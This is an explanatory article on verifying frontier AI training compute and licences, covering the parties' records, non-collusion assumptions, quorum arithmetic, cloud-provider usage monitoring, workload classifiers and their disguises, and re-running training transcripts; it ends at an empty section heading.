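# Checks on compute use and licences for frontier AI by parties assumed not to collude

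## What is checked, by whom, and what it means not to collude

Governments and researchers have proposed regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, through the computing power ("compute") used to train them. Such a scheme has to establish how much compute a developer used, whether it had permission to use that much, and whether the record of that use is true. Many proposals have one organisation keep the record, another grant permission, and a third test the record. This division offers no protection if the organisations secretly cooperate, and proposals often don't state the assumption that they won't.

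### Why regulators count compute

Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for measuring compute: outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that large training runs need, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and operations can be counted. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that chip supply is concentrated, since one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Data and algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone who has them can copy them.

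European law already uses such a count. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (July 2026 wording, from the European Commission's page *Classification of general-purpose AI models as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*). The developer then has to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without new legislation. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update. MLex, a regulatory news service, had earlier reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

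Whatever the threshold, someone has to know whether a training run exceeds it. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States under a 2023 executive order since revoked, and the United Kingdom under its voluntary scheme all relied on developers' self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm those figures or to check that developers had disclosed every relevant run.

### The parties and their records

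Six kinds of organisation can take part in a check. The developer trains the model and declares the compute used. The data-centre owner runs the chips and keeps its own records of chip-hours and power, at least for billing. The chip maker builds in the secret keys that chips use to sign messages. A licence issuer, normally a regulator, grants permission. In some designs this permission is an operating licence, a signed, expiring digital message without which a chip stops or slows down. The verifier tests particular claims, for instance by re-execution, which means repeating part of a computation to check the recorded result. An auditor examines an organisation's behaviour over a period, and may also audit the verifier. The prover is the party whose computing is being checked, usually the developer or the data-centre owner.

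One organisation can hold several of these roles. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the compute provider confirms the notification before granting access. A developer that owns its data centres would be confirming its own notification. A common operator is a company or state that runs, owns or controls two parties that a design treats as separate.

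The most basic check is compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the declared and checked computing and compares the total with what the chips could have done. For example, ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in thirty days. If the developer declares one training run of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold, 1.7 × 10^25 operations are unexplained. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the gap may be idle time, or it may include a second, undeclared run. The verifier can't tell which from the developer's declaration and needs evidence from the chips or from whoever runs them.

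*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips could supply that evidence. A meter on the chip records clock cycles or some other indicator of activity. The chip signs each measurement with a private key, and the verifier confirms which chip it came from using the matching public key, received before the measurements begin. The developer could still report measurements from only some of its chips, which the paper identifies as a danger, so the verifier also needs a separate source of information about which chips were in the cluster.

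A prover might also rewrite its record once it knows which part the verifier will inspect. Designs prevent this by having the prover publish a commitment in advance, in the form of a hash of the record. A hash is a fixed-length number calculated from a file, and finding a second file with the same number is infeasible in practice. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019), in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, describe commitments as hiding a value while binding their publisher to it, but warn that these two properties may not be enough. In a sealed-bid auction, some commitment schemes would let a bidder turn a rival's commitment into one for a related bid without knowing the rival's bid. A commitment also doesn't show that a record is true, since a prover can commit to a false one.

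Two hardware features are meant to help check whether reported information is true. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to keep code and data from the machine's owner. Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which software it is running. Ansari explains that on Nvidia's H100, an AI chip with a TEE, both features depend on keys fused into the chip at manufacture. Anyone who accepts the attestation is therefore trusting the manufacturer as well as the cryptography.

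### The non-collusion assumption

The non-collusion assumption is that named parties do not share secrets or coordinate false statements. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, an Internet Architecture Board document by Kühlewind, Pauly and Wood, treats this assumption explicitly in the context of internet privacy. It describes services that route a web request through two operators. The first, a relay, knows who the user is but cannot read the request, and the second, a gateway, reads the request without knowing who sent it. If the operators compare their traffic, they can link every request to its user. Kühlewind and colleagues call non-collusion "a fundamental requirement" and acknowledge that no technical protocol can currently guarantee it. Even if the operators make no deal with each other, an outsider may be able to combine their data if each operator passes its data to outsiders.

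Checks on compute carry an additional risk because a data-centre owner and a verifier can agree on a false figure, whereas the relay and the gateway do their damage by pooling true information. The assumption of no collusion therefore has to cover lying as well as leaking. If a design does not include a written version of the assumption, a reader can derive it by supposing that two of the parties share every key and every file, then working out what they could do that neither could do alone.

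Applied to compute checks, this exercise turns up three harmful coalitions.

**Prover and verifier hide a violation.** The data-centre owner leaves a training run out of its log, and the inspector, who should have noticed the omission, signs the log anyway. This harms the public, other states, and developers who kept to the limit, all of whom relied on the certificate. Cryptography does little to protect them because every signature is genuine.

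**A verifier could collude with a rival to steal the prover's secrets.** A thorough check may expose model weights, training code or a cluster's layout, which a competitor or foreign intelligence service would want. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a site's location or capacity could reveal other sensitive facts, and describes a trade-off between transparency and security. Verification equipment could also contain a backdoor, so the Board considers multilateral audits of the equipment's hardware and software necessary.

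**Several authorities jointly abuse their power over a chip owner.** Regulators who can switch off a data centre over a safety violation can also switch it off over a trade dispute. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because whoever controls the switch gains political leverage that many states would find unacceptable. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) caution in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that hardware built to reveal the largest training runs could also be used to surveil people who use the same chips legitimately.

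Making one coalition less likely can make another more likely. A rival state is unlikely to help a prover hide something but likely to steal its secrets, while the reverse is true of a friendly domestic agency. Kühlewind and colleagues recommend adding parties to make collusion harder to arrange, but also note that this can increase the number of entities that users must trust not to collude. Adding a party makes collusion harder if an attacker needs every party to cooperate, but can make it easier if any two are enough, because the attacker has more parties to choose from.

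### Shared faults

Parties can also fail together without colluding. If a data-centre owner and its verifier use the same signing software, an attacker who finds one flaw in it can alter both the log and the check on it. Brandão and colleagues distinguish common from independent compromise, and list levels at which components can differ, including operating system, vendor, location and processor architecture.

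A fault in one party can also do harm, so each party added to a scheme adds another system that somebody has to secure. Kühlewind and colleagues imagine a gateway that, through a programming error, writes the requests it decrypts to a public place. The users' names would stay separate from the requests, but the contents would be exposed, and users who had gone directly to the website would have avoided the leak.

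Collusion and shared faults need different remedies. The threat of a fine gives managers a reason to refuse a corrupt deal, but it has no effect on an undiscovered bug. Buying software from two suppliers removes many shared bugs, but it does not make it harder for managers to collude.

### How many parties have to be honest

Some designs require a quorum (k of n), meaning that an action needs valid signatures from at least k of n named parties. It takes k dishonest signers to forge an approval and n − k + 1 to block one, since only k − 1 others are then left to sign. Brandão and colleagues give matching limits for a single signing key divided among n holders, any k of whom can sign. The key stays secret if an attacker compromises up to k − 1 holders, and signing can ideally continue after the loss of n − k.

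More signers may have to be honest to keep an application secret than to prevent a wrongful approval. Suppose five regulators each receive a developer's full application, and three must sign to approve it. Three honest regulators are enough to prevent a wrongful approval or to issue a rightful one, but all five must be honest to keep the application secret, because any one of them could leak it. If four must sign, two honest regulators are enough to prevent a wrongful approval, but a rightful one needs four and secrecy still needs all five. Brandão and colleagues warn against assuming that a higher threshold directly means higher security.

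Their example is a signing key split into three shares, all of which are needed to sign. Any two holders together learn nothing about the key, but any one holder can block the signature by staying silent or spoil it by contributing a wrong share. The harm from a spoiled signature depends on the recipient. A chip that tests signatures would reject it, and the result would be a delay. Parties that must agree on a common sequence of events, such as the keepers of a joint log, can face a stricter requirement. In a standard setting for that problem, more than two thirds of them must be honest.

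A small calculation shows what a common operator costs. Take a 2-of-3 quorum and assume, purely for illustration, that each signer has a 5% chance of turning dishonest, whether through a bribe, a threat or a break-in, independently of the others. Forgery becomes possible when at least two have turned:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725

This is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single signer. Now let one operator hold two of the three keys. If that operator turns, it can forge approvals without help, so the probability is 5%. It can also block every approval alone. The third signer has lost all influence, since its signature can neither complete an approval that the operator refuses nor prevent one that the operator grants. On paper there are three signatures, and in effect there is one. The same arithmetic gives the figures for other quorums:

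| Arrangement | Forgery possible | Blocking possible |
|---|---|---|
| One signer | 5% | 5% |
| 2 of 3, separate operators | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 2 of 3, one operator holds two keys | 5% | 5% |
| 3 of 3, separate operators | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 3 of 3, one operator holds two keys | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 of 5, separate operators | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 3 of 5, one operator holds two keys | 0.725% | 0.725% |

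A 3-of-5 quorum with one double holder is exactly as safe as a 2-of-3 quorum with none, so a larger group can tolerate some common ownership. In the 3-of-3 rows, the common operator makes forgery twenty times as likely, but it makes malicious blocking less likely because fewer independent parties can refuse. Whether that is a loss depends on whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals do more damage.

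All these figures assume independence, which rules out both collusion and shared faults. Suppose the three signers are separate but use the same software, which has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that gives an attacker all their keys. The chance of forgery under the 2-of-3 rule then rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725, or about 1.7%. Adding signers who use the same software cannot bring it below 1%. The count of separate signers can also be wrong from the start. Brandão and colleagues describe the Sybil attack, in which one entity creates several identities that the others accept as distinct members. The danger arises where a group cannot check whether a newcomer is legitimate. A possible mitigation is to make each membership harder to obtain, for example by requiring the newcomer to solve a cryptographic puzzle. More controlled groups may instead require newcomers to prove that they belong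 to an allowed set, for instance with a certificate signed by an authority.

### Means of keeping parties apart

Designers can separate the parties through separate keys, separate hardware, separate ownership, law and payment. Separate keys stop one party from signing in another's name if no administrator can access both. Separate hardware limits shared faults if the suppliers differ, and it keeps a party's secrets from an owner who could open the machine. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions neutral data centres that rival parties would build and guard jointly.

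Keys and hardware cannot prevent collusion between two parties when one owner gives orders to both. Kühlewind and colleagues discuss Privacy Pass, a system of anonymous tokens in which one entity may run both the services that issue the tokens and the website that accepts them. Users can then keep some protection only if the timing of issuing and accepting a token does not match and they appear under a different network address in each step. Separate ownership removes the common owner, although two companies in the same country may still answer to the same government.

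Laws and contracts can forbid collusion that technology cannot prevent. Kühlewind and colleagues suggest contracts that prohibit logging or sharing data, with audits to confirm compliance. When their text was still a draft, Vittorio Bertola (2022) objected in *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning* that contracts make companies more dependent on each other. According to another message in the discussion, the two operators assumed not to collude did have a contract with each other in the deployments seen by then. The objection is a good one against contracts between the two parties, but it is weaker against duties that a statute imposes on each of them separately. It is also weaker against the whistleblower protections that the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts among its means of verification, since an employee on either side can expose a deal.

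Payment is the least technical of the five. Bertola had in mind pairs of companies that both make their money by profiling their users, and a ban on sharing data does not change what the combined data would be worth to them. Payment can give the parties to a compute check a similar reason to collude. A verifier that depends on the prover's fees risks its income by reporting a violation, and a data-centre owner that reports one may lose its largest customer.

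## Cloud companies as keepers of the usage record

When an AI developer rents chips, the company that owns them records their use so that it can bill for it. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that regulators use such records to check what AI developers report. They call the record keepers "compute providers". Most are large clouds such as Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, but the term also covers firms like Meta that run data centres mainly for their own use.

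The idea comes from banking. Banks identify their customers, keep records of payments and report suspicious ones, so the financial regulator does not have to watch every account. In the cloud version, a developer tells the cloud company what it intends to run, for instance several small training runs rather than one large one. The cloud company compares this declaration with how its chips are actually used and reports any mismatch to the regulator. It could also withhold chips until the developer has notified the government of a large run, as in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme. Most records would stay with the cloud company unless a law or a warrant required it to hand them over.

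This arrangement protects the public against a developer that under-reports or hides a run. Heim and colleagues discuss collusion only where the cloud company and the developer are closely linked, and they don't state a general non-collusion assumption. Their design still implies one, because if a cloud company and its customer agreed on a false usage figure, the regulator would receive two matching reports and have no reason to doubt either.

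### What the cloud company already knows

Cloud companies hold several kinds of data that would help with a check, and some are much easier to fake than others. A customer supplies its own name, address and payment details, and can lie about all of them. Heim and colleagues judge that a customer would find it very difficult or impossible to alter the billing record, which lists the hardware it rented and the hours it used. Cloud companies also measure power consumption and network traffic to keep their clusters running properly, and some record how busy each chip and its memory are. A customer can distort these measurements by changing its program, but this usually reduces performance. Cloud companies don't normally inspect the customer's code, training data or model.

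Fake identities matter because a developer could rent chips through several companies that it secretly owns. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include tracing who ultimately owns or controls the customer. Checking every cloud customer this way would be impractical, but it is more realistic for the few who rent enough hardware to train a frontier model, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips.

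### From chip-hours to FLOP

A chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour. To convert chip-hours into FLOP, the cloud company needs the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which is the share of that peak that the chip actually reaches:

FLOP ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilisation

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 chips for 60 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. The bill shows 28.8 million chip-hours. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation the estimate falls to 4.1 × 10^25, and at 30% or 50% it would be 3.1 or 5.2 × 10^25. The cloud company knows the hours and the peak speed, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from utilisation.

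Measurements can narrow that range. Many chips have performance counters that record how many instructions they execute, and memory traffic also indicates how hard a chip is working. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done, though calibrating each type of device would help.

Even an exact total is only an upper bound on any single training run, since the customer may have divided the hours among several jobs. The cloud company needs no further checks if the total is below the legal threshold, but if it is above, somebody has to find out what the chips were used for.

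Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to estimate the rate of computing as well as the total. A developer could train a model halfway at one cloud and finish it at another, keeping both totals below the threshold. The first cloud company could still tell from the rate that the developer had rented a cluster large enough for a reportable run. Ansari describes a related proposal by Egan and Heim, in which the cloud company counts each customer's chip-hours and issues warnings at set fractions of the threshold. The company would not need to see the customer's code or data.

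### Telling training from other work

Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and produces an output. In the backward pass, which takes about twice as many operations, the program calculates how each weight contributed to the error. The optimizer update then adjusts the weights. Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. These differences show up in power consumption and memory traffic, and a program called a classifier can learn to recognise them from labelled examples.

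Ansari cites a classifier accuracy of 95%, as do Heim and colleagues. The figure comes from work on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains technical measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Ansari describes the classifier as identifying AI training, but Heim and colleagues describe it as distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures, which is not obviously the same task as telling training from inference.

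The setting was also cooperative, with nobody trying to fool the classifier. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on a few hardware configurations, so the data were probably more uniform than a commercial cloud's. They also think even a 5% error rate may be too high if each false alarm triggers a report to a regulator.

Two studies from 2026 have since tested classifiers against disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips supply once per second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected data from about 1,400 runs on nine chip models and distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. In their test without disguises, the false-positive rate was about 3%, so a cloud company checking 1,000 harmless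 jobs would wrongly flag about 30.

Rahman and Tajdari then devised 20 families of disguise over five rounds, improving the classifier after each one. The disguises included slowing the chip down, mixing training with inference, and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test the classifier against unfamiliar disguises, they trained it on 19 families and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 95.2% for disguises designed without access to the classifier, and 92.2% when those designed by studying it were included. Accuracy stayed below 90% for five families and ranged from 43% to 87% on the hardest cases. Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, with accuracy of 99.6% or better. That is encouraging for detecting large runs, but the biggest machines in the test had eight data-centre chips, while a frontier cluster has tens of thousands.

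These results apply to a cloud customer, who controls its own programs but not the host software that takes the readings. The hardware's owner controls both, so Rahman and Tajdari's method works against an owner only if the chips prevent it from altering or fabricating the readings.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tried to avoid that dependence with an external probe. They clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. An auditor could own such a sensor, so the chip's owner would have to change the computation to change the reading. A classifier using these recordings distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data.

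They then tested four ways of disguising training as inference. A developer can split the optimizer update into smaller chunks, slow the work down ("throttling"), dilute it with decoy inference, or dilute low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifier caught, first when its training data contained no disguises and then when it contained the other three disguises.

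| Disguise | Classifier trained without disguises | Classifier trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Chunked optimizer update | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Dilution with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Diluted LoRA, with an extra rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The extra rule checks for the short, deep dip in power that an optimizer update causes. Gargiulo and Kulp added it specifically to catch diluted LoRA, so the last row is weaker evidence about disguises nobody has thought of yet. But LoRA restricts which weights a developer can change, so it is better suited to adapting an existing model than to training a frontier model from scratch.

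The four disguises in this study also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A cloud company would bill the customer for the extra time. A developer that fools the classifier therefore has to explain more chip-hours, for example by pointing to enough paying users to account for that much inference.

Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, with models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Their method also requires physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site. It would be a poor replacement for a cloud company's ordinary records, but it could be useful where nobody can trust the record keeper.

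### When the cloud company has a stake in the result

A cloud company can check a customer's reported compute use against its own record, which comes from equipment the customer doesn't control. If Google trains a model in its own data centres, Google produces both the developer's declaration and the data-centre record. A regulator then learns nothing if the two match, since the same managers could have ordered both.

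Investment is a less clear-cut problem. A cloud company that owns shares in a developer profits if the developer succeeds, but it may have no say in what the developer reports, so it isn't necessarily a common operator. Heim and colleagues see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" in such partnerships because both companies gain from rapid progress. Their examples from early 2024 were OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. The US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into these partnerships that January. Because companies can sell stakes and change hosts, a regulator would need an up-to-date list of each developer's investors and cloud hosts before deciding whose records to treat as independent.

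A developer may rent from a cloud company that trains competing models. The two have less reason to lie for each other, but the cloud company learns how much compute its competitor uses and when.

Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by classifying its own training as internal use. For companies that own their cloud or have close ties to it, they propose several further measures:

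- **Inspections and spot checks.** The regulator visits the data centre and obtains evidence of its own.
- **A chip registry.** Sellers report sales and transfers of advanced chips, so the regulator can calculate a maximum for the owner's computing without relying on the owner's logs.
- **Whistleblower schemes.** An employee who knows about a false report can expose it.
- **Licences and prudential rules.** These would set standards for how a compute provider must be run, including its independence from customers, and a provider that broke them could lose its licence or its access to advanced chips.
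- **Antitrust action.** Competition authorities limit the partnerships that give the two companies most reason to collude.

Inspections and registries do the most to replace the lost check, because they give the regulator a figure from outside the company. A licence gives the company more to lose by lying but doesn't reveal a lie. Whistleblowing requires an honest person who knows enough to report, which is more likely for a large run that hundreds of staff work on than for a few altered entries in a log.

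Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests giving auditors continuous, anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, and later having inspectors confirm that the reports match what they find on site. Without the inspections, auditors would have to rely on the owners' own reports. Belfield also mentions Shavit's proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip fails to answer in time, it may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing. Re-execution goes further by testing the training record itself. All of these checks shift trust from the cloud company to the auditor, whose independence then matters as much as the cloud company's did.

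### Runs split across several clouds

An honest cloud company can still miss a training run if it sees only part of it. A developer can divide a run among several clouds, just as money launderers divide a large payment into small ones to stay below a bank's reporting limit. One company can easily add up usage across its own data centres, but it can't see what its customer does elsewhere. Ansari notes that classification also becomes less accurate when training spans several providers.

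Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes it impractical to split a training run among clouds. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten clouds to stay below it on each. Few companies have enough chips for even one share, and training across many sites is slow and difficult. This argument is persuasive for a run ten times the threshold, but two or three clouds are enough to split a run that is only slightly above it.

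Cloud companies could catch these smaller splits by pooling their figures for each customer, but the figures are commercially sensitive and sharing them may raise antitrust problems. Heim and colleagues call for providers to exchange information in a way that preserves privacy, and leave the choice of protocol open. One candidate is the method behind Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University published in 2017 for collecting statistics about users without seeing any individual's data. Each participant splits its number into random-looking shares and sends them to separate servers, called aggregators, which add up what they receive and publish only the sums.

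Suppose three cloud companies have supplied one developer with 4, 3 and 5 units of computing, where a unit is 10^25 FLOP. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. The first company picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 61, and sends it to aggregator A. It sends 43 to aggregator B, because 61 + 43 = 104, which leaves 4. The other companies split their own figures in the same way.

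| | True figure | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Second cloud | 3 | 20 | 83 |
| Third cloud | 5 | 97 | 8 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 12 | 78 | 34 |

Aggregator A publishes 78 and aggregator B publishes 34. Anyone can add the two to get 112, which is 12 modulo 100, or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. No single cloud supplied as much as 10^26 FLOP, so only the total shows that the developer may have exceeded a threshold set at that level. Aggregator A learns nothing about the first cloud's figure from the number 61, since every figure from 0 to 99 is compatible with it. A real system would use a modulus much larger than 100, because with 100 a total of 104 would look like 4.

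The secrecy depends on the two aggregators not colluding. An operator running both could add 61 and 43 to recover the first cloud's figure, then do the same for the others. The clouds can also collude. Once the total is public, the first two can subtract their own figures from 12 and find that the third supplied 5.

Even with separate operators, one aggregator can falsify the total without knowing any cloud's figure. If aggregator B publishes 24 instead of 34, the sum is 102, which leaves 2 after subtracting 100, and the developer appears to have used a sixth of the true amount. An inspector who compared both aggregators' shares with the published sums would detect this, but those shares would also reveal every cloud's figure. A third aggregator would improve secrecy but add another party able to falsify the total.

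Prio partly defends against dishonest participants by having each one attach a proof that its hidden number is within a permitted range, which the aggregators check together. This would stop a cloud from entering 95, which acts as minus 5 in this arithmetic and would cancel out another cloud's figure. But the third cloud could still enter 0 instead of 5, because 0 is a permitted value. The scheme also depends on cloud companies' identity checks to establish that the three accounts belong to the same developer.

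### The legal position in the United States

The United States briefly began to build such a system. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. It also required owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' existence and location, and cloud companies to report certain large training runs by foreign customers. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce proposed a rule to carry out the cloud provisions, under which reports would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and IP addresses. Heim and colleagues pointed out that the order did not require cloud companies to report domestic customers' runs, which those customers would report themselves.

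President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, still described the Commerce proposal as a draft rule that autumn. Ansari mentions other proposed US rules that would stop foreign parties from renting computing power equivalent to that of chips they are barred from buying.

If Congress or an agency revived the reporting duty, customers might challenge it under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The amendment restricts the government and does not normally apply to a private company that searches its own systems. Lu argues that a cloud company could become an agent of the government if the law forced it to search customers' data and it had no business reason to do so. The search would then have to meet the same constitutional standard as a police search.

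Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. Lu concludes that the 2024 draft rule would not have made cloud companies government agents either, since it required them to report what they knew without ordering them to monitor anyone. A duty to examine training data or break a customer's encryption would be much harder to defend. Lu thinks it could also violate the First Amendment by compelling companies to write code that contradicts their privacy promises.

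The legal case for collecting usage figures is stronger. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no constitutional right to privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu expects courts to treat records of purchased computing similarly. Courts have not settled the question, and a duty to run a training classifier on every customer would be harder to defend in court than a duty to report chip-hours. The classifier would also use usage figures, but the government would be ordering the cloud company to search them for violations.

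Foreign customers have a further reason to worry about cooperation between a cloud company and its government. Heim and colleagues cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist national intelligence work when directed, and US surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the government access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. For these customers, the scheme needs a second non-collusion assumption, that the cloud company and its home state do not pool what they know to steal secrets. Confidential computing, which runs a customer's work inside a TEE, reduces what the cloud company could hand over. It hides the code and data but not the hours billed.

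## Training records re-run by an outside party

A cloud company's bill shows how many chip-hours a developer used, but not what the chips computed. An outside party can learn more about that by repeating part of the training. The same starting weights, data and settings should produce nearly the same model on any suitable machine, so if a developer submits a false training record, the repeated run may not match it.

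Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed an inspection system around re-running training records, for governments that want to check companies or each other. (Chinchilla is a 2022 language model.) Shavit assumes that the party being inspected, called the prover, will break the rules only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt.

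### From the chip to the transcript

A large model has too many weights for one chip's memory, so each chip in a training cluster holds a portion called a shard. In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, interrupts the work at random moments and copies the shard to storage that the developer controls. It then hashes the copy and stores the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to. The timing must be random because a developer that knew the schedule could load fake weights just before each snapshot.

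An inspector later picks chips at random from a directory of chips and their owners. For each one, the inspector checks the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. This can happen in the data centre, or the developer can send the server to a neutral site. Shavit wants physical inspections because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, but most ways of doing so leave damage that is very hard to hide.

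The inspector can't tell from a hash what the chip was doing, so the developer has to supply a training transcript. The transcript contains the training code and settings, the data in the order the model processed them, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the developer hands over only hashes of these files, which commits it to their contents.

The verifier then chooses segments of the transcript, each running from one checkpoint to the next. The two sides re-run them on a cluster that both trust and that is disconnected from the outside world. The developer loads the real files, and the cluster checks that they match the hashes. The cluster then repeats the training steps from the first checkpoint in the segment and compares the result with the shard from the inspected chip. The segment passes if the difference is within a small tolerance. The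 verifier never sees the files, but it can have the cluster test them against the rules, for instance by measuring total compute or the finished model's benchmark performance.

A passing segment shows that the transcript is consistent, but the developer might still have invented it. The developer could falsely claim that a snapshot contains the random weights from the start of a run. It could also report one long run as several short ones, each beginning where the last ended. To address both, Shavit would require the starting weights to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can reproduce them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a related trick called "glue-ing", in which the developer presents segments of different runs as consecutive parts of one.

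Shavit also suggests having the firmware log a hash of the settings and data when training begins. The developer couldn't then tailor a false transcript to a snapshot, because the hash would be logged before the snapshot existed. It's unclear whether this would work for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data during training.

When Shavit wrote, there was no proven method of detecting false transcripts. The closest was proof of learning, a 2021 scheme for showing who trained a model, but researchers had already found ways to forge its proofs. Detecting false transcripts is harder, since the cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to pay twice the cost of training to hide it. But the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, because the developer must commit to a transcript before it knows which tests the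 verifier will run.

The chip logging has not been built yet either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its feasibility as medium, with a time frame of one to five years.

### How many chips to inspect

An inspection produces evidence only if the chip took part in the forbidden run and saved a snapshot of it. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and the rules set a limit of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Performing that many operations in a year takes about 4,030 chips, or 4.03% of the stock. Shavit assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, at random times. The probability that a chip has saved at least one within 30 days is then 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Each inspection has a 0.0403 × 0.95 = 3.83% chance of finding evidence, and the number needed for a 90% chance of success is

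ln(1 − 0.9) / ln(1 − 0.0383) ≈ 59

That is about five inspections a month. The calculation covers only runs of at least twice the limit. A snapshot from the first 1.27 × 10^26 operations does not prove that a run exceeded the limit, because the developer might have stopped before then.

Smaller runs are harder to find. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, among ten million chips three times as fast, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

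These figures also assume that developers don't pool their chips. If four equally sized companies each supplied a quarter of the chips for the run in the example, 59 inspections at one of them would have only a 43% chance of finding evidence. Shavit considers pooling most likely where a government can force several firms to take part. An international verifier could treat all the world's chips as one stock, but it would then need many more inspections.

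Some chips would be exempt. Scientists use the same hardware for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no reliable way to tell such work from AI training. The guarantee therefore covers only chips the developer opens to monitoring.

### Who must not cooperate with whom

Shavit discusses two kinds of collusion: developers pooling chips, and a chip maker helping a developer by writing firmware with a backdoor that disables logging. The other entries in the table come from working through the steps of the design and asking what would happen if each party lied.

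| Party | What it could falsify | Whom it must not help |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its transcript, or the origin of the chips it uses | Other developers |
| Chip maker | The firmware that takes snapshots | The developer |
| Keeper of the chip directory | The list from which inspectors draw | The developer |
| Inspector | The hashes and the report on tampering | The developer |
| Verifier's staff | The random choice of chips and segments | The developer |
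| Operator of the trusted cluster | The pass or fail result | The developer, or rivals that want its secrets |

Outside the first row, one corrupt party is often enough to defeat the check. If the chip maker disables the snapshots, even honest inspectors will find nothing. This is a particular problem with Google, which designs its own AI chips and trains models on them, so it would be writing the firmware that records its own training. Shavit recommends open-source designs for a chip's security components, so that verifiers who distrust the chip maker can look for backdoors themselves.

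The trusted cluster has to satisfy both the verifier, who worries that it could pass a false training record, and the developer, who worries that it could leak confidential information. Shavit suggests that a third party could run the cluster, or that the two sides could oversee it jointly if they can't agree on a third party.

### Sampling segments of a record

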